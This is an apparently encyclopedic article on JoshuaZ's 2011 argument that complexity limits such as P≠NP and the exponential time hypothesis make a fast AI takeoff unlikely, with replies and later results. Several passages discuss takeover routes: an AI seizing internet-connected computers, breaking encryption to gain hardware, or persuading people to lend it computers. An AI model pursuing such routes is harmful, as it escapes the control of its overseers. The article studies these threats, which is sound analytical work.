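# JoshuaZ's argument that computational complexity makes a fast AI takeoff unlikely

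## JoshuaZ, the fast-takeoff debate and the complexity theory it needs

JoshuaZ, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, argued in 2011 that artificial intelligence is unlikely to rise to overwhelming power very quickly. He based this on computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. If the conjecture P≠NP holds in a strong sense, an AI that tried to improve its own software quickly would keep running into problems that no program can solve efficiently in general. He thought this made an explosive rise much less likely, though still possible.

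JoshuaZ is a mathematician who commented often on LessWrong in the early 2010s. His fullest statement of the argument is in the comments under XiXiDu's *What To Do*, an April 2011 post about whether the mathematician John Baez should work on the environment or AI safety. He made the case more briefly that November, under the post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. His authorship of the April comments is inferred from their content, which matches comments that carry his handle. Both sets of comments even credit the same user, cousin_it, for one objection.

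He described complexity theory as "near my field" but admitted that he did not know much about approximation algorithms, which he used as evidence. He also said he might be biased, since people like to think that their own subject matters. In April he asked readers whether he should expand the comment into a proper post with citations, so the argument they were answering was a draft.

### The fast-takeoff picture

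In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. If the gains from each round make the next round quicker, progress accelerates. A fast takeoff, which LessWrong users call FOOM, is a rise from roughly human-level AI to overwhelming capability within hours, days or weeks. In the version JoshuaZ was answering, the AI gains control of its light cone (every place its influence could ever reach) "in a matter of hours or at most weeks". He agreed that there was probably a lot of room for minds better than human ones, but he doubted that an AI would improve that fast.

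Another commenter under *What To Do* explained why someone might expect a takeoff within hours. The field of AI was then about half a million hours (some 57 years) old, and computer elements can run about a million times faster than human thought. At that speed, half a million hours of thinking would take half an hour. If most of the field's discoveries had depended on researchers' thinking and not on faster chips, an AI that understood AI theory and had plenty of fast hardware might match all the field's past gains in a few hours or weeks.

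JoshuaZ aimed his argument at accounts of fast takeoff that rely much more on software than on hardware. Software is central to these accounts because an AI can rewrite a program immediately, whereas new chips need factories and people to run them. He left out the case of an AI seizing a large share of the world's internet-connected computers, and agreed that such an AI would probably become very powerful regardless of computational complexity.

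The dispute was already a few years old. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, in a long series of blog posts, whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected slower growth spread over many systems. The book that collects the exchange also includes a transcript of their 2011 debate in person and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky on takeoff dynamics. *New report* (2013), Yudkowsky's announcement of that report, still offered only a "tentative methodology" for formalising such theories so that historical experience could rule some of them out. Complexity theory at least had exact definitions, and JoshuaZ was not the only one to use it. Gwern discusses a similar argument by the writer Ramez Naam, who opens his objections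 to a fast takeoff with the computational difficulty of protein folding.

### P, NP and the problems in them

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the time to solve them grows as the input gets longer. An input's length is the number of symbols needed to write it down, so a 100-digit number has length 100, even though its value is far larger. JoshuaZ corrected another commenter on this point.

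P is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in time that grows as a polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check, in polynomial time, a proposed solution that would make the answer "yes". Everything in P is also in NP. No one has proved whether everything in NP is also in P, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

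The travelling salesman problem shows how checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. The task is to decide whether a round trip can visit every city on a list without exceeding a mileage limit, given the distances between the cities. Checking a proposed trip only requires adding up the distances, but finding one by brute force is much harder, since 20 cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips. Graph colouring is the problem of deciding whether a given number of colours is enough to colour every point in a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A familiar example is colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true.

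NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, so a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems that are also in NP. SAT, graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem with a mileage limit are all NP-complete. Either all NP-complete problems have efficient solutions or none do. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, puts their number in the tens of thousands in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

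Finding the shortest possible trip, with no limit given, is NP-hard, but it is not in NP as defined here because it is not a yes-or-no question. Go on boards of any size is harder still. Solving SAT only requires deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists, while deciding whether a Go position is a win requires determining whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to the end of the game.

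BQP is the class of problems a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. A quantum computer does not simply try every answer at once and pick out the right one. Most researchers doubt that BQP contains the NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. JoshuaZ considered it much less certain that BQP excludes these problems than that P≠NP, so he limited his claim to ordinary computers.

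### What P≠NP would and would not establish

P≠NP means that no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. It concerns how quickly the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger. Comparing two algorithms on a machine that performs a billion steps a second shows how much this growth matters. One needs n³ steps for a formula with n variables, and the other needs 2ⁿ.

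| Variables | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125,000 | about 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 216,000 | about 0.2 milliseconds | about 10¹⁸ | 36 years |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

On a machine a thousand times faster, the 2ⁿ algorithm could handle about 60 variables in the same 13 days instead of 50, because ten more variables multiply the work by 1,024. With the n³ algorithm, the same upgrade would let the machine handle formulas ten times as long. An AI limited to exponential algorithms would therefore gain very little on such problems from better hardware, and if P≠NP holds in a strong sense, it could not escape the exponential growth by writing better software either.

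P versus NP is about infinite families of questions, not any single instance, as Aaronson (2019) told a reader in *NP-complete Problems and Physics*. JoshuaZ made the same point by noting that anyone can plan a trip through four cities by hand, whether or not P equals NP. The conjecture that P≠NP also concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of each size, so typical inputs may be easy. Fortnow notes that P≠NP could hold in a world where SAT solvers and neural networks "work just fine" on the problems people care about. Conversely, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

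P≠NP alone would not guarantee that even the worst cases are impractical to solve. An algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps eventually outgrows every polynomial, but at 50 variables it needs only about 4 billion steps, or four seconds on the machine above. JoshuaZ saw this gap, so he wrote of P≠NP "in a strong sense", meaning that NP-complete problems are not only outside P but far from practical to solve in general.

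### The exponential time hypothesis

One way to make "strong" precise is the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant c greater than zero, possibly small, such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, so the time grows exponentially. In April 2011, JoshuaZ cited the hypothesis as a conjecture that, if true, would put "severe limits" on improvement in graph colouring, the travelling salesman problem and other practical tasks.

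OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026 with an AI-written algorithm, and Anthropic soon released its own paper. Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), where the O omits a constant multiplier. That exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

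But it grows only slightly more slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to one, a formula with a million variables still gives an exponent of about 970,000. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical SAT solvers. That method records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it.

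The faster 3-SAT algorithm affects JoshuaZ's examples differently. It doesn't improve on the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which take roughly 2ⁿ time for n cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. It does make colouring a network with three colours easier in theory, because a 3-SAT formula for that problem needs only three variables per point, one for each colour. The refutation also doesn't disprove P≠NP, since 3-SAT could take less than fully exponential time and still have no polynomial-time algorithm. JoshuaZ's argument was conditional on the hypothesis, so the limits he drew from it now need separate support, though they may still hold for other reasons.

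### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP is still open. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that he believes P≠NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, which makes that kind of confidence hard to justify. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public project that set AI agents to work on the problem on 22 November. After about twenty hours, they had 457 lemmas that had passed the proof checker Lean, but no answer. Maier notes that effort is only part of the difficulty, because mathematicians have proved that whole families of proof techniques cannot settle the question.

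On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of P≠NP that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. It is about computing polynomials using only addition and multiplication. The standard example compares two functions of a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both functions add up the same products, except that the determinant gives some of them minus signs.

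The signs allow cancellations that make the determinant easy to compute, so it belongs to VP, the polynomials that a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can produce. The permanent belongs to VNP, whose members are sums of exponentially many values of a VP polynomial, and it is as hard as anything in that class. Anthropic's proof establishes that the permanent of an n-by-n grid needs at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, where the Ω hides a constant. This grows faster than any polynomial, but Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations. Even for the permanent, nearly all the gap between "not polynomial" and "hopeless in practice" is still open.

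VP≠VNP also does not imply P≠NP. An ordinary program can inspect individual bits and branch on them, and arithmetic circuits may be much weaker. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow illustrates the difference with two similar questions. Deciding whether even a very shallow circuit of ANDs and ORs can ever output "true" is NP-complete. Deciding whether an arithmetic circuit of the VP kind ever outputs anything but zero is easy, because one can feed it random numbers and check the output. In his view, the new proof gives no way to handle the full power of ordinary computation.

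JoshuaZ ended his long April 2011 comment by saying that he would "sleep better at night" once someone had proved P≠NP. VP≠VNP is a different theorem, and it raised Aaronson's confidence in P≠NP only from 95% to 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted.

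## The argument that self-improvement runs into NP-hard problems

JoshuaZ's comments from 2011 amount to an argument in four steps:

1. To become overwhelmingly powerful within hours or weeks, an AI would need large gains from rewriting its own software, because new hardware takes too long to build.
2. Improving itself would involve NP-hard tasks. His usual examples were graph colouring, which comes up in memory management, and variants of the travelling salesman problem, which come up in circuit design.
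3. If P≠NP in a strong sense, no program can solve these tasks efficiently in general.
4. The AI would therefore gain less and less from each round of improvement, and the gains would start shrinking early.

The word "early" rests on a further claim of his, that many basic algorithms are already close to the best possible.

### Software, hardware and the reach of the claim

An AI could also speed itself up by getting more hardware. JoshuaZ thought this would be hard to do quickly without either molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) or many cooperative people with access to chip factories. Designing better chips also involves NP-hard problems, so he expected an AI whose software had stopped improving to get diminishing returns from hardware too. One commenter replied that an AI could persuade people to lend it their idle computers, as Google had done with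 its Google Compute project. JoshuaZ answered that a fast takeoff would be even less likely if it depended on borrowed computers.

Another commenter compared complexity limits to the physical limits on intelligence, which are real but too far above human level to matter in practice. JoshuaZ rejected the comparison. He estimated that computers' energy efficiency could keep improving at its usual rate for about forty years before reaching physical limits, whereas strong versions of the exponential time hypothesis would restrict software much sooner. Because those versions imply the ordinary hypothesis, its refutation disproves them too, so his reply now needs another basis. He added that complexity limits would probably matter little to an AI that could invent and build new physical systems.

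JoshuaZ claimed only that a fast takeoff was less likely. In the comments on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he presented the argument as a reason for more research, not as "a slamdunk against runaway self-improvement". He also repeated his worry about being biased towards his own field, calling it a "major danger". One commenter replied that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was interested in finding complexity results about self-improvement, but didn't know whether anything had come of it.

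### Whether self-improvement needs these problems

One objection is that an AI could improve at a vast number of easier problems and leave the NP-hard ones alone. JoshuaZ replied that the tasks involved in self-improvement are among the hard ones. Another commenter thought he had picked the wrong tasks, since the central problem of machine intelligence is inductive inference, which means learning patterns from data and using them to predict. JoshuaZ answered that many forms of induction are NP-hard too, and that an accurate model is of little use if it takes too long to run.

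He was right about the hardness, but it has not stopped progress in machine learning. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with just three nodes can fit a given set of training examples exactly. Engineers can still train networks with billions of adjustable numbers because they don't need the best possible settings and their data aren't chosen to make training as hard as possible. So a task can be central to self-improvement and NP-hard in general without holding an AI back much.

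### Real instances have structure

The LessWrong user cousin_it made this kind of objection directly to JoshuaZ, arguing that an AI would usually need to solve only the instances of NP-complete problems that come up in the real world. These probably have regularities that make them easier than the general case.

JoshuaZ called this objection an "excellent point" and wrote that it had convinced him that P≠NP might be a much smaller barrier than he had thought. He added that regularities might also make hardware design problems easier. His own example was protein folding. Most mathematical models of it are at least NP-hard, but people care only about a restricted form of the problem. Real proteins usually fold quickly, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of their structures with close to experimental accuracy.

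His two main examples are also easier in practice than in the worst case. A well-known test instance of the travelling salesman problem, taken from chip design, has 85,900 points. The best general method with a guaranteed running time would need around 2^85,900 steps, a number with more than 25,000 digits. In 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest tour and proved that it was the shortest, using about 136 years of processor time spread over many machines. Their program computes lower bounds on the length of any tour, which lets it discard huge numbers of possibilities without examining each one.

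Most of that effort went into proving that no shorter tour exists, which an AI designing a chip wouldn't need to do. Keld Helsgaun's program LKH, which improves a tour by repeatedly swapping a few of its links, has found an optimal tour for the same instance without proving it optimal. On a map of about 1.9 million places around the world, it has found a tour at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

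These results partly support JoshuaZ's conclusion, but for a different reason. If a chip's wiring or drilling route is already within 1% of the shortest, even a perfect solver can shorten it by no more than 1%, so returns on that task would diminish whether or not P equals NP. He later made a similar point when he said that even someone who can search haystacks very fast won't find a gold needle if none of the needles are gold.

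Graph colouring comes up when a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, decides where to keep a program's variables. A processor has a small number of registers, its fastest storage slots, and two variables in use at the same time can't normally share one. The compiler can represent each variable as a point and join any two in use together with a line. Assigning registers then means colouring the points, with one colour per register. Gregory Chaitin and colleagues at IBM showed in 1981 that any network of such points and lines can arise from some program, which makes the general problem NP-complete.

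Around 2005, several groups of researchers independently discovered that the problem becomes easy if the program is first converted into static single assignment form, in which each variable receives its value at only one place in the code. Many compilers already do this conversion. The resulting networks are chordal, meaning that every loop of four or more points has a link between two points that aren't neighbours on the loop. A simple method colours such networks with the fewest possible colours, in time roughly proportional to their size.

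After the rewriting, the compiler still has to choose which values to move to slower memory if there are too few registers. It also has to remove the extra copying instructions that the rewriting creates. Both tasks are NP-hard in general, but compilers handle them well enough with rules of thumb. Cousin_it's objection therefore holds for the colouring itself and is at least plausible for the other two tasks.

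JoshuaZ still defended the examples. In comments under *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, a LessWrong post from early 2015 or before, someone argued that real physics is local, so practical networks have few lines per point and plenty of structure to exploit. JoshuaZ answered that many hard problems are made of local pieces, and the difficulty lies in how the pieces fit together. (His authorship of the comments described here is inferred from their content and from a reply that names him.) He said that tough instances of the bottleneck travelling salesman problem, which asks for the tour whose longest single leg is as short as possible, do show up in chip design. This is a fair answer to the claim that locality makes problems easy, but he gave no evidence of how common the tough instances are.

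### Random instances and Deolalikar's proof

In April 2011 JoshuaZ added that random instances of most NP-complete problems are generally easy, so an AI might not run into hard ones even if its problems had no special structure. In the later thread he held nearly the opposite view, that the average cases of most natural NP-complete problems look "about as hard as the worst cases". He called his reasons "essentially empirical" and said the question was at the limits of his knowledge. Another commenter thought the research he cited showed only that people can generate hard random instances, not that a typical instance is hard.

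Random SAT fits neither of his descriptions, because its difficulty depends on the number of clauses. In 3-SAT, each clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so a random formula with n variables and r clauses per variable has (2 × (7/8)^r)^n satisfying assignments on average. This average falls below one when r passes about 5.19, and formulas with a higher ratio almost never have a solution. In experiments, nearly all large formulas have a solution below about 4.27 clauses per variable, and nearly none do above it.

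When there are far fewer clauses than this, simple methods usually find a solution quickly. Solvers that must give a definite yes or no are slowest near the changeover, where small formulas can take far longer than much bigger ones elsewhere. Even there, some methods are good at finding solutions. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation, which can solve formulas with up to a million variables just below the changeover.

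Proofs that a formula has no solution can be very long. Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that this is true of almost all random formulas with a fixed, large enough number of clauses per variable, which need exponentially long proofs in a system called resolution. The clause-learning solvers used in practice rely on resolution, so the limit applies to them too. Uriel Feige's random 3-SAT hypothesis is that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify most of these random formulas as unsolvable without sometimes wrongly certifying a solvable one. *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* says experts have no consensus on whether the hypothesis is true.

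JoshuaZ also cited a failed proof as evidence that random instances are easy. In August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs circulated a claimed proof that P≠NP. *P ≠ NP?* (2010), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, predicted on 9 August that the proof was flawed, and an update on 11 September called it wrong. JoshuaZ thought it had failed partly because NP "looks easy on average", in that random k-SAT (where each clause has k variables) statistically resembles 2-SAT, which is in P.

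Deolalikar tried to infer hardness from how the solutions of random k-SAT are arranged. With enough clauses, the solutions split into many separate clusters, and he argued that no polynomial-time algorithm could solve a problem whose solutions are arranged this way. Critics pointed to XORSAT, in which each clause specifies whether an odd or even number of its variables are true. Its solutions form similar clusters, but a computer can solve it in polynomial time by treating the clauses as equations and eliminating the variables one at a time. An argument based only on the clusters would therefore wrongly imply that XORSAT is hard.

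JoshuaZ was right that the statistics failed to separate hard problems from easy ones, but that doesn't make random k-SAT easy. *Respect the P v NP Problem* explains that P≠NP is so hard to prove because a proof must rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, however strange, and such an algorithm doesn't have to do "any searching at all". For example, Gaussian elimination solves XORSAT without searching through assignments.

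The instances that compilers and chip designers work on come from programs and circuits people have designed, not from random formulas. This makes cousin_it's point about structure more relevant to the argument than either of JoshuaZ's claims about averages.

### When a near-optimal answer is enough

A different commenter pointed out in April 2011 that people optimising something are usually happy to get close to the best answer, or just to beat their previous guess. JoshuaZ replied that for some problems, getting close is as hard as finding the exact optimum. He noted that several approximation algorithms from the 1970s are the best possible if P≠NP, and took this as a sign that researchers reach the limits of approximation quickly.

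The reply is very strong for general graph colouring. Anyone can colour a network of n points with n colours by giving every point its own. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, for any fixed ε above zero, it is NP-hard to guarantee a number of colours within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum. So unless P=NP, no efficient method can guarantee much better than this trivial answer in the worst case. Even if a network needs only three colours, it is NP-hard to find a colouring with five colours.

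The travelling salesman problem is equally hard to approximate if the distances can be arbitrary numbers. Suppose someone wants to know whether a network of n points has a round trip that visits every point once and uses only the network's lines, which is an NP-complete problem. They can set the distance between two points to 1 if a line joins them and to 1,000n if not. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length n. Otherwise every tour is longer than 1,000n. A program that always found a tour within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest would therefore solve the NP-complete problem, and the same method works for any other factor.

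But this depends on distances that no map could have. With ordinary distances, going from one place to another through a third is never shorter than going directly, so two points can't be 1,000n apart if both are at distance 1 from a third. Nicos Christofides showed in 1976 that a polynomial-time algorithm can then always find a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest length. For points on a flat surface with straight-line distances, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell found methods in the 1990s that can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum, although they take longer as the percentage shrinks.

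For ordinary distances in general, it is NP-hard to guarantee a tour within a factor of 123/122, or about 0.8%, of the shortest. The gap between that factor and 1.5 is large, but the proven limit is far too small to stop an AI from making useful improvements. Circuit boards and chips are flat, so JoshuaZ's reply has little force for many of the routing problems he had in mind. For colouring, his reply applies to arbitrary networks, but much less to the chordal ones that compilers can produce.

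In the later thread he tried to strengthen the reply with the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each line in a network has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. According to the conjecture, with enough colours it is NP-hard to tell networks where some colouring satisfies at least 99% of the rules from those where no colouring satisfies more than 1%. In *Hardness of Approximation* (2014), Khot describes how the conjecture connects approximation with analysis and geometry.

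JoshuaZ's example was vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few points as possible so that every line in a network has at least one chosen end. A simple method is to pick any line with neither end chosen, choose both ends, and repeat until no such line is left. Any solution must include at least one end of each line picked, so this method never chooses more than twice the minimum number of points. JoshuaZ explained that guaranteeing a solution within about 1.3 times the minimum was already known to be NP-hard, and that the conjecture would raise this factor to essentially 2. If the conjecture is true, he wrote, "one should doubt recursive self-improvement will happen in general".

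He nonetheless leaned slightly towards thinking it false, and later evidence points both ways. *Truth vs Proof* (2012) describes how researchers built instances to defeat one algorithm after another, but then found that a stronger method, called sum-of-squares, could solve them in polynomial time. Later, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a closely related conjecture with looser rules, which *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes as significant progress towards the original. Their result raises the limit for vertex cover to about 1.41, assuming only P≠NP. JoshuaZ had said that this kind of independent proof should make people more confident in the conjecture.

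Even the full conjecture would only weakly support his conclusion about self-improvement. The factor of 2 limits what an algorithm can guarantee for every network, but an algorithm may do far better on particular networks. No one knows how to use the conjecture to derive a similarly large limit for travelling salesman problems with ordinary distances.

### The loopholes he listed

JoshuaZ also listed ways an AI could get around the barrier even if P≠NP. The most ordinary is that an exponential algorithm might be fast enough at every problem size that matters. A method that needs 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential, but a machine doing a billion steps a second could use it to handle 50,000 variables in about 13 days. He still thought "polynomial" was a decent rule of thumb for "practical", with exceptions. *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI*, another LessWrong post,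 likewise calls complexity "a soft limit in some circumstances", since people can often write more efficient programs, add hardware or solve a different problem instead.

Getting past encryption might also give an AI control of many computers, and with them the extra hardware that JoshuaZ's argument assumes it lacks. He noted that no known encryption system relies on an NP-complete problem, so nearly all encryption might be breakable even if P≠NP in a strong sense. An AI could instead exploit mistakes in how people had implemented the encryption.

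JoshuaZ was more worried about quantum computers. *Fighting Hype with Hype*, a post on Aaronson's blog, explains that nobody knows how to prove that quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently, even assuming that ordinary computers can't. The best general speed-up known is Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps. For a formula with 100 variables, it would cut the search from about 10³⁰ steps to about 10¹⁵. If quantum steps were as fast as ordinary ones, the time would fall from 40 trillion years to 13 days, but a formula with 200 variables would again take 40 trillion years. Grover's algorithm alone would therefore only increase the size of the problems that could be solved in a practical time, but JoshuaZ thought a better quantum algorithm was plausible enough that running an AI on a practical quantum computer "would be a bad idea".

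His most exotic loophole was a closed timelike curve, a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. A computer could receive a proposed solution from the future and check it. If the solution worked, the computer would send it back in time unchanged. Otherwise it would send back the next candidate. If a solution exists, the only consistent history is one in which the message is already correct. Aaronson and John Watrous proved in 2008 that computers with such curves could efficiently solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes all of NP. JoshuaZ wasn't worried about this, because an AI able to build such a device would already have undergone a fast takeoff or be very close to it.

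## How much room is left for better algorithms

JoshuaZ's second argument is that many of the basic procedures programs rely on are already close to the fastest possible, so an AI that rewrote them would gain little speed. This argument doesn't depend on P≠NP. In the April 2011 comments under *What To Do*, he concluded that an AI trying to take off "probably cannot focus primarily on modifying software".

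### Procedures already near the limit

One of his examples was finding the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. Around 300 BC, Euclid described a method that needs at most 500 divisions for two 100-digit numbers, and any method has to read all the digits.

Multiplication has improved more. The school method takes about a trillion steps to multiply a pair of million-digit numbers, while methods based on the fast Fourier transform take roughly 20 million. JoshuaZ accepted that this speed-up of a very old procedure was unexpected, but thought there was little left to gain. Later work supports him. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that multiplies n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, which most researchers believe is the best possible. It improves on a 1971 method by a factor of only about log log n, and only for numbers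 far too long to store on any computer.

He also discussed computing determinants. The standard method for an n-by-n grid of numbers takes about n³ operations, and by 2011 researchers had lowered the exponent to slightly less than 2.4. The exponent can't go below 2, because the grid has n² entries to read.

JoshuaZ's weakest example was linear programming, which means maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum, such as total profit, within limits that are also expressed as weighted sums. He called the available algorithms close to optimal "in many ways", but admitted that the situation was more complicated. The mathematician Martin Grötschel studied a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. According to a December 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and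 better algorithms for about 43,000. This was a single benchmark, but it shows how much algorithms can still improve on a problem that theorists already consider efficiently solvable. Elsewhere in the thread, JoshuaZ agreed that some practical programs had become much faster without moving to a better complexity class.

### RSA-129 and Amdahl's law

JoshuaZ himself gave one of the best examples of a better algorithm beating forecasts based on hardware, under rwallace's LessWrong post *The Curve of Capability*, subtitled *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*. rwallace argued that each doubling of resources tends to produce the same increase in capability. For example, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points to a chess program. On this view, even an AI that helps improve itself should progress at a steady exponential rate, with no sudden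 explosion.

JoshuaZ replied that better algorithms often help much more than faster computers. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA encryption system published RSA-129, a 129-digit product of two primes, as a challenge. JoshuaZ recalled an estimate that factoring it would take about 10¹⁵ years at one operation per nanosecond. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, cutting this to one year would have taken about a century.

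JoshuaZ wrote that someone factored RSA-129 "only a few years later", but it took 17 years. According to the University of Washington's *State of the Art in Factoring*, Carl Pomerance invented the quadratic sieve in 1981, and in 1994 a project used it on about 1,000 computers to factor RSA-129 in eight months. The method finds two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. The greatest common divisor of x − y and N is then often a factor of N other than 1 or N.

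Ignoring smaller terms, the quadratic sieve takes about e^√(ln N × ln ln N) steps, or 6 × 10¹⁷ for RSA-129. The older estimate comes to about 3 × 10³¹ steps, roughly 50 trillion times as many. The sieve's last step is to compute a greatest common divisor, one of the procedures JoshuaZ considered nearly optimal. An AI might likewise find much better ways to combine procedures that it can't speed up individually.

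Later progress in factoring looks more like what he predicted. The number field sieve, developed around 1990, is still the best published general method for very large numbers. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* describes fairly smooth growth in factoring records over about two decades, while the computing hardware behind them grew ten-thousand-fold. AI Impacts could not tell how much of the progress came from the hardware.

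Programmers have still found ways to run the same method faster. The announcement in *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier on Security, 2019) describes a test on the discrete logarithm problem, which is related to factoring and can also be solved with the number field sieve. The team ran its software on the same type of machine that another group had used for a smaller record. The main step would have taken 25% less time than it had for that group, even though the new problem was harder. Scientific American reports that someone has since factored the 260-digit number RSA-260 but has given almost no details of the method, so it is unclear whether anyone has found a better one.

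Rwallace answered the RSA-129 example with a general version of Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains when only part of it gets faster. If a task takes 5% of the running time, removing it makes the program only about 5% faster. Jordan, a commenter who worked in applied mathematics, replied that many breakthroughs in that field had sped up the major part of a problem. Rwallace answered that every such problem is a small part of some bigger one, which Jordan called moving the goalposts. JoshuaZ pointed out that in factoring, "the entire problem" is how quickly one can factor.

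Amdahl's law is simple arithmetic, so the dispute is about what share of the work an AI could speed up. If an AI could make 90% of its research instantaneous but the other 10% took as long as before, the research would go ten times faster.

### Skills that machines lacked

Under *What To Do*, a commenter objected that JoshuaZ was looking at the wrong algorithms. The commenter argued that humans had many skills AI systems of the time lacked, which suggested that programs could be much better. Humans were also unlikely to be near the limit of useful intelligence, because they were the first species on Earth to build a civilisation. An AI that improved at enough skills could gain a strategic advantage even without finding a better way to compute a determinant.

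JoshuaZ agreed, and noted that mathematicians proved in 2002 that testing whether a number is prime is in P, which people in the early 1970s would probably not have expected. But he replied that even with the enormous speed-up in thinking that the commenter had calculated, thousands of hours of further research on factoring might produce only "a very difficult proof" that the existing sieves are about as good as possible.

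The commenter accepted this for some problems, but saw no reason to expect it for most problems that matter in practice. JoshuaZ replied that many practical problems are NP-hard. He agreed that people's mental abilities are probably far from optimal, but doubted that human skills such as recognising faces would help an AI take off. His doubt is reasonable for face recognition, but much less so for programming and mathematical research, which are also human skills and could help an AI improve itself.

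Another commenter thought the central problem was learning patterns from data, and tried to estimate how much better programs could get at it. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, because it needs to store only what it failed to predict. The commenter estimated that a perfect program could compress the Wikipedia extract used in the Hutter Prize, a compression contest, about 25% better than the current champion. The commenter argued that a harder test would show a wider gap, just as a bigger Go board would give a perfect player a larger advantage over human champions.

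The commenter who had compared complexity limits to distant physical ones similarly objected that ruling out superhuman competence would require a specific reason why no algorithm could achieve it in the real world. Hardness results about randomly generated textbook problems don't provide one. JoshuaZ has no good answer to this if his argument is about how capable AI could eventually become, but his main claim was about how quickly it could get there.

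### Yudkowsky on returns to thinking

Yudkowsky does not appear to have replied directly to JoshuaZ's 2011 comments, but he answered a similar argument in 2013, when a reader of *New report* suggested that the analysis needed to consider computational complexity more. (The attribution to Yudkowsky rests on replies that call the commenter Eliezer.) He took P≠NP for granted and still expected a fast takeoff, because his picture of one didn't include "anyone trying to do anything NP-hard at any point", except in trivially small cases.

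He argued that protein folding can't be NP-hard, since real proteins fold without exotic physics. Other commenters pointed out that nature may only have to solve the easy or small cases. They also distinguished predicting how a given protein folds from designing one that does a particular job, which could be much harder. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had found useful proteins through small changes to existing ones, so the search can't be hopeless. Evolution's success is good evidence that an AI could improve on known proteins, but much weaker evidence that it could design arbitrary ones.

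Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) focuses on "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more thinking. The question is whether this process dies out or keeps accelerating. If returns are logarithmic, with base 2, a million units of thinking would yield about 20 units of improvement. Reinvesting those would yield about 4, then 2, then 1, then almost nothing.

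Yudkowsky thought the evidence favoured much better returns. One of his arguments was that human ancestors' brains kept growing even though large brains need a lot of energy. He took this as a sign that extra brain size became more valuable over time, probably because evolution also improved how brains were wired. This is evidence against sharply diminishing returns up to human level, but it doesn't show that returns stay high beyond that level, where JoshuaZ expected the difficulties to start.

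### Whether each improvement gets harder

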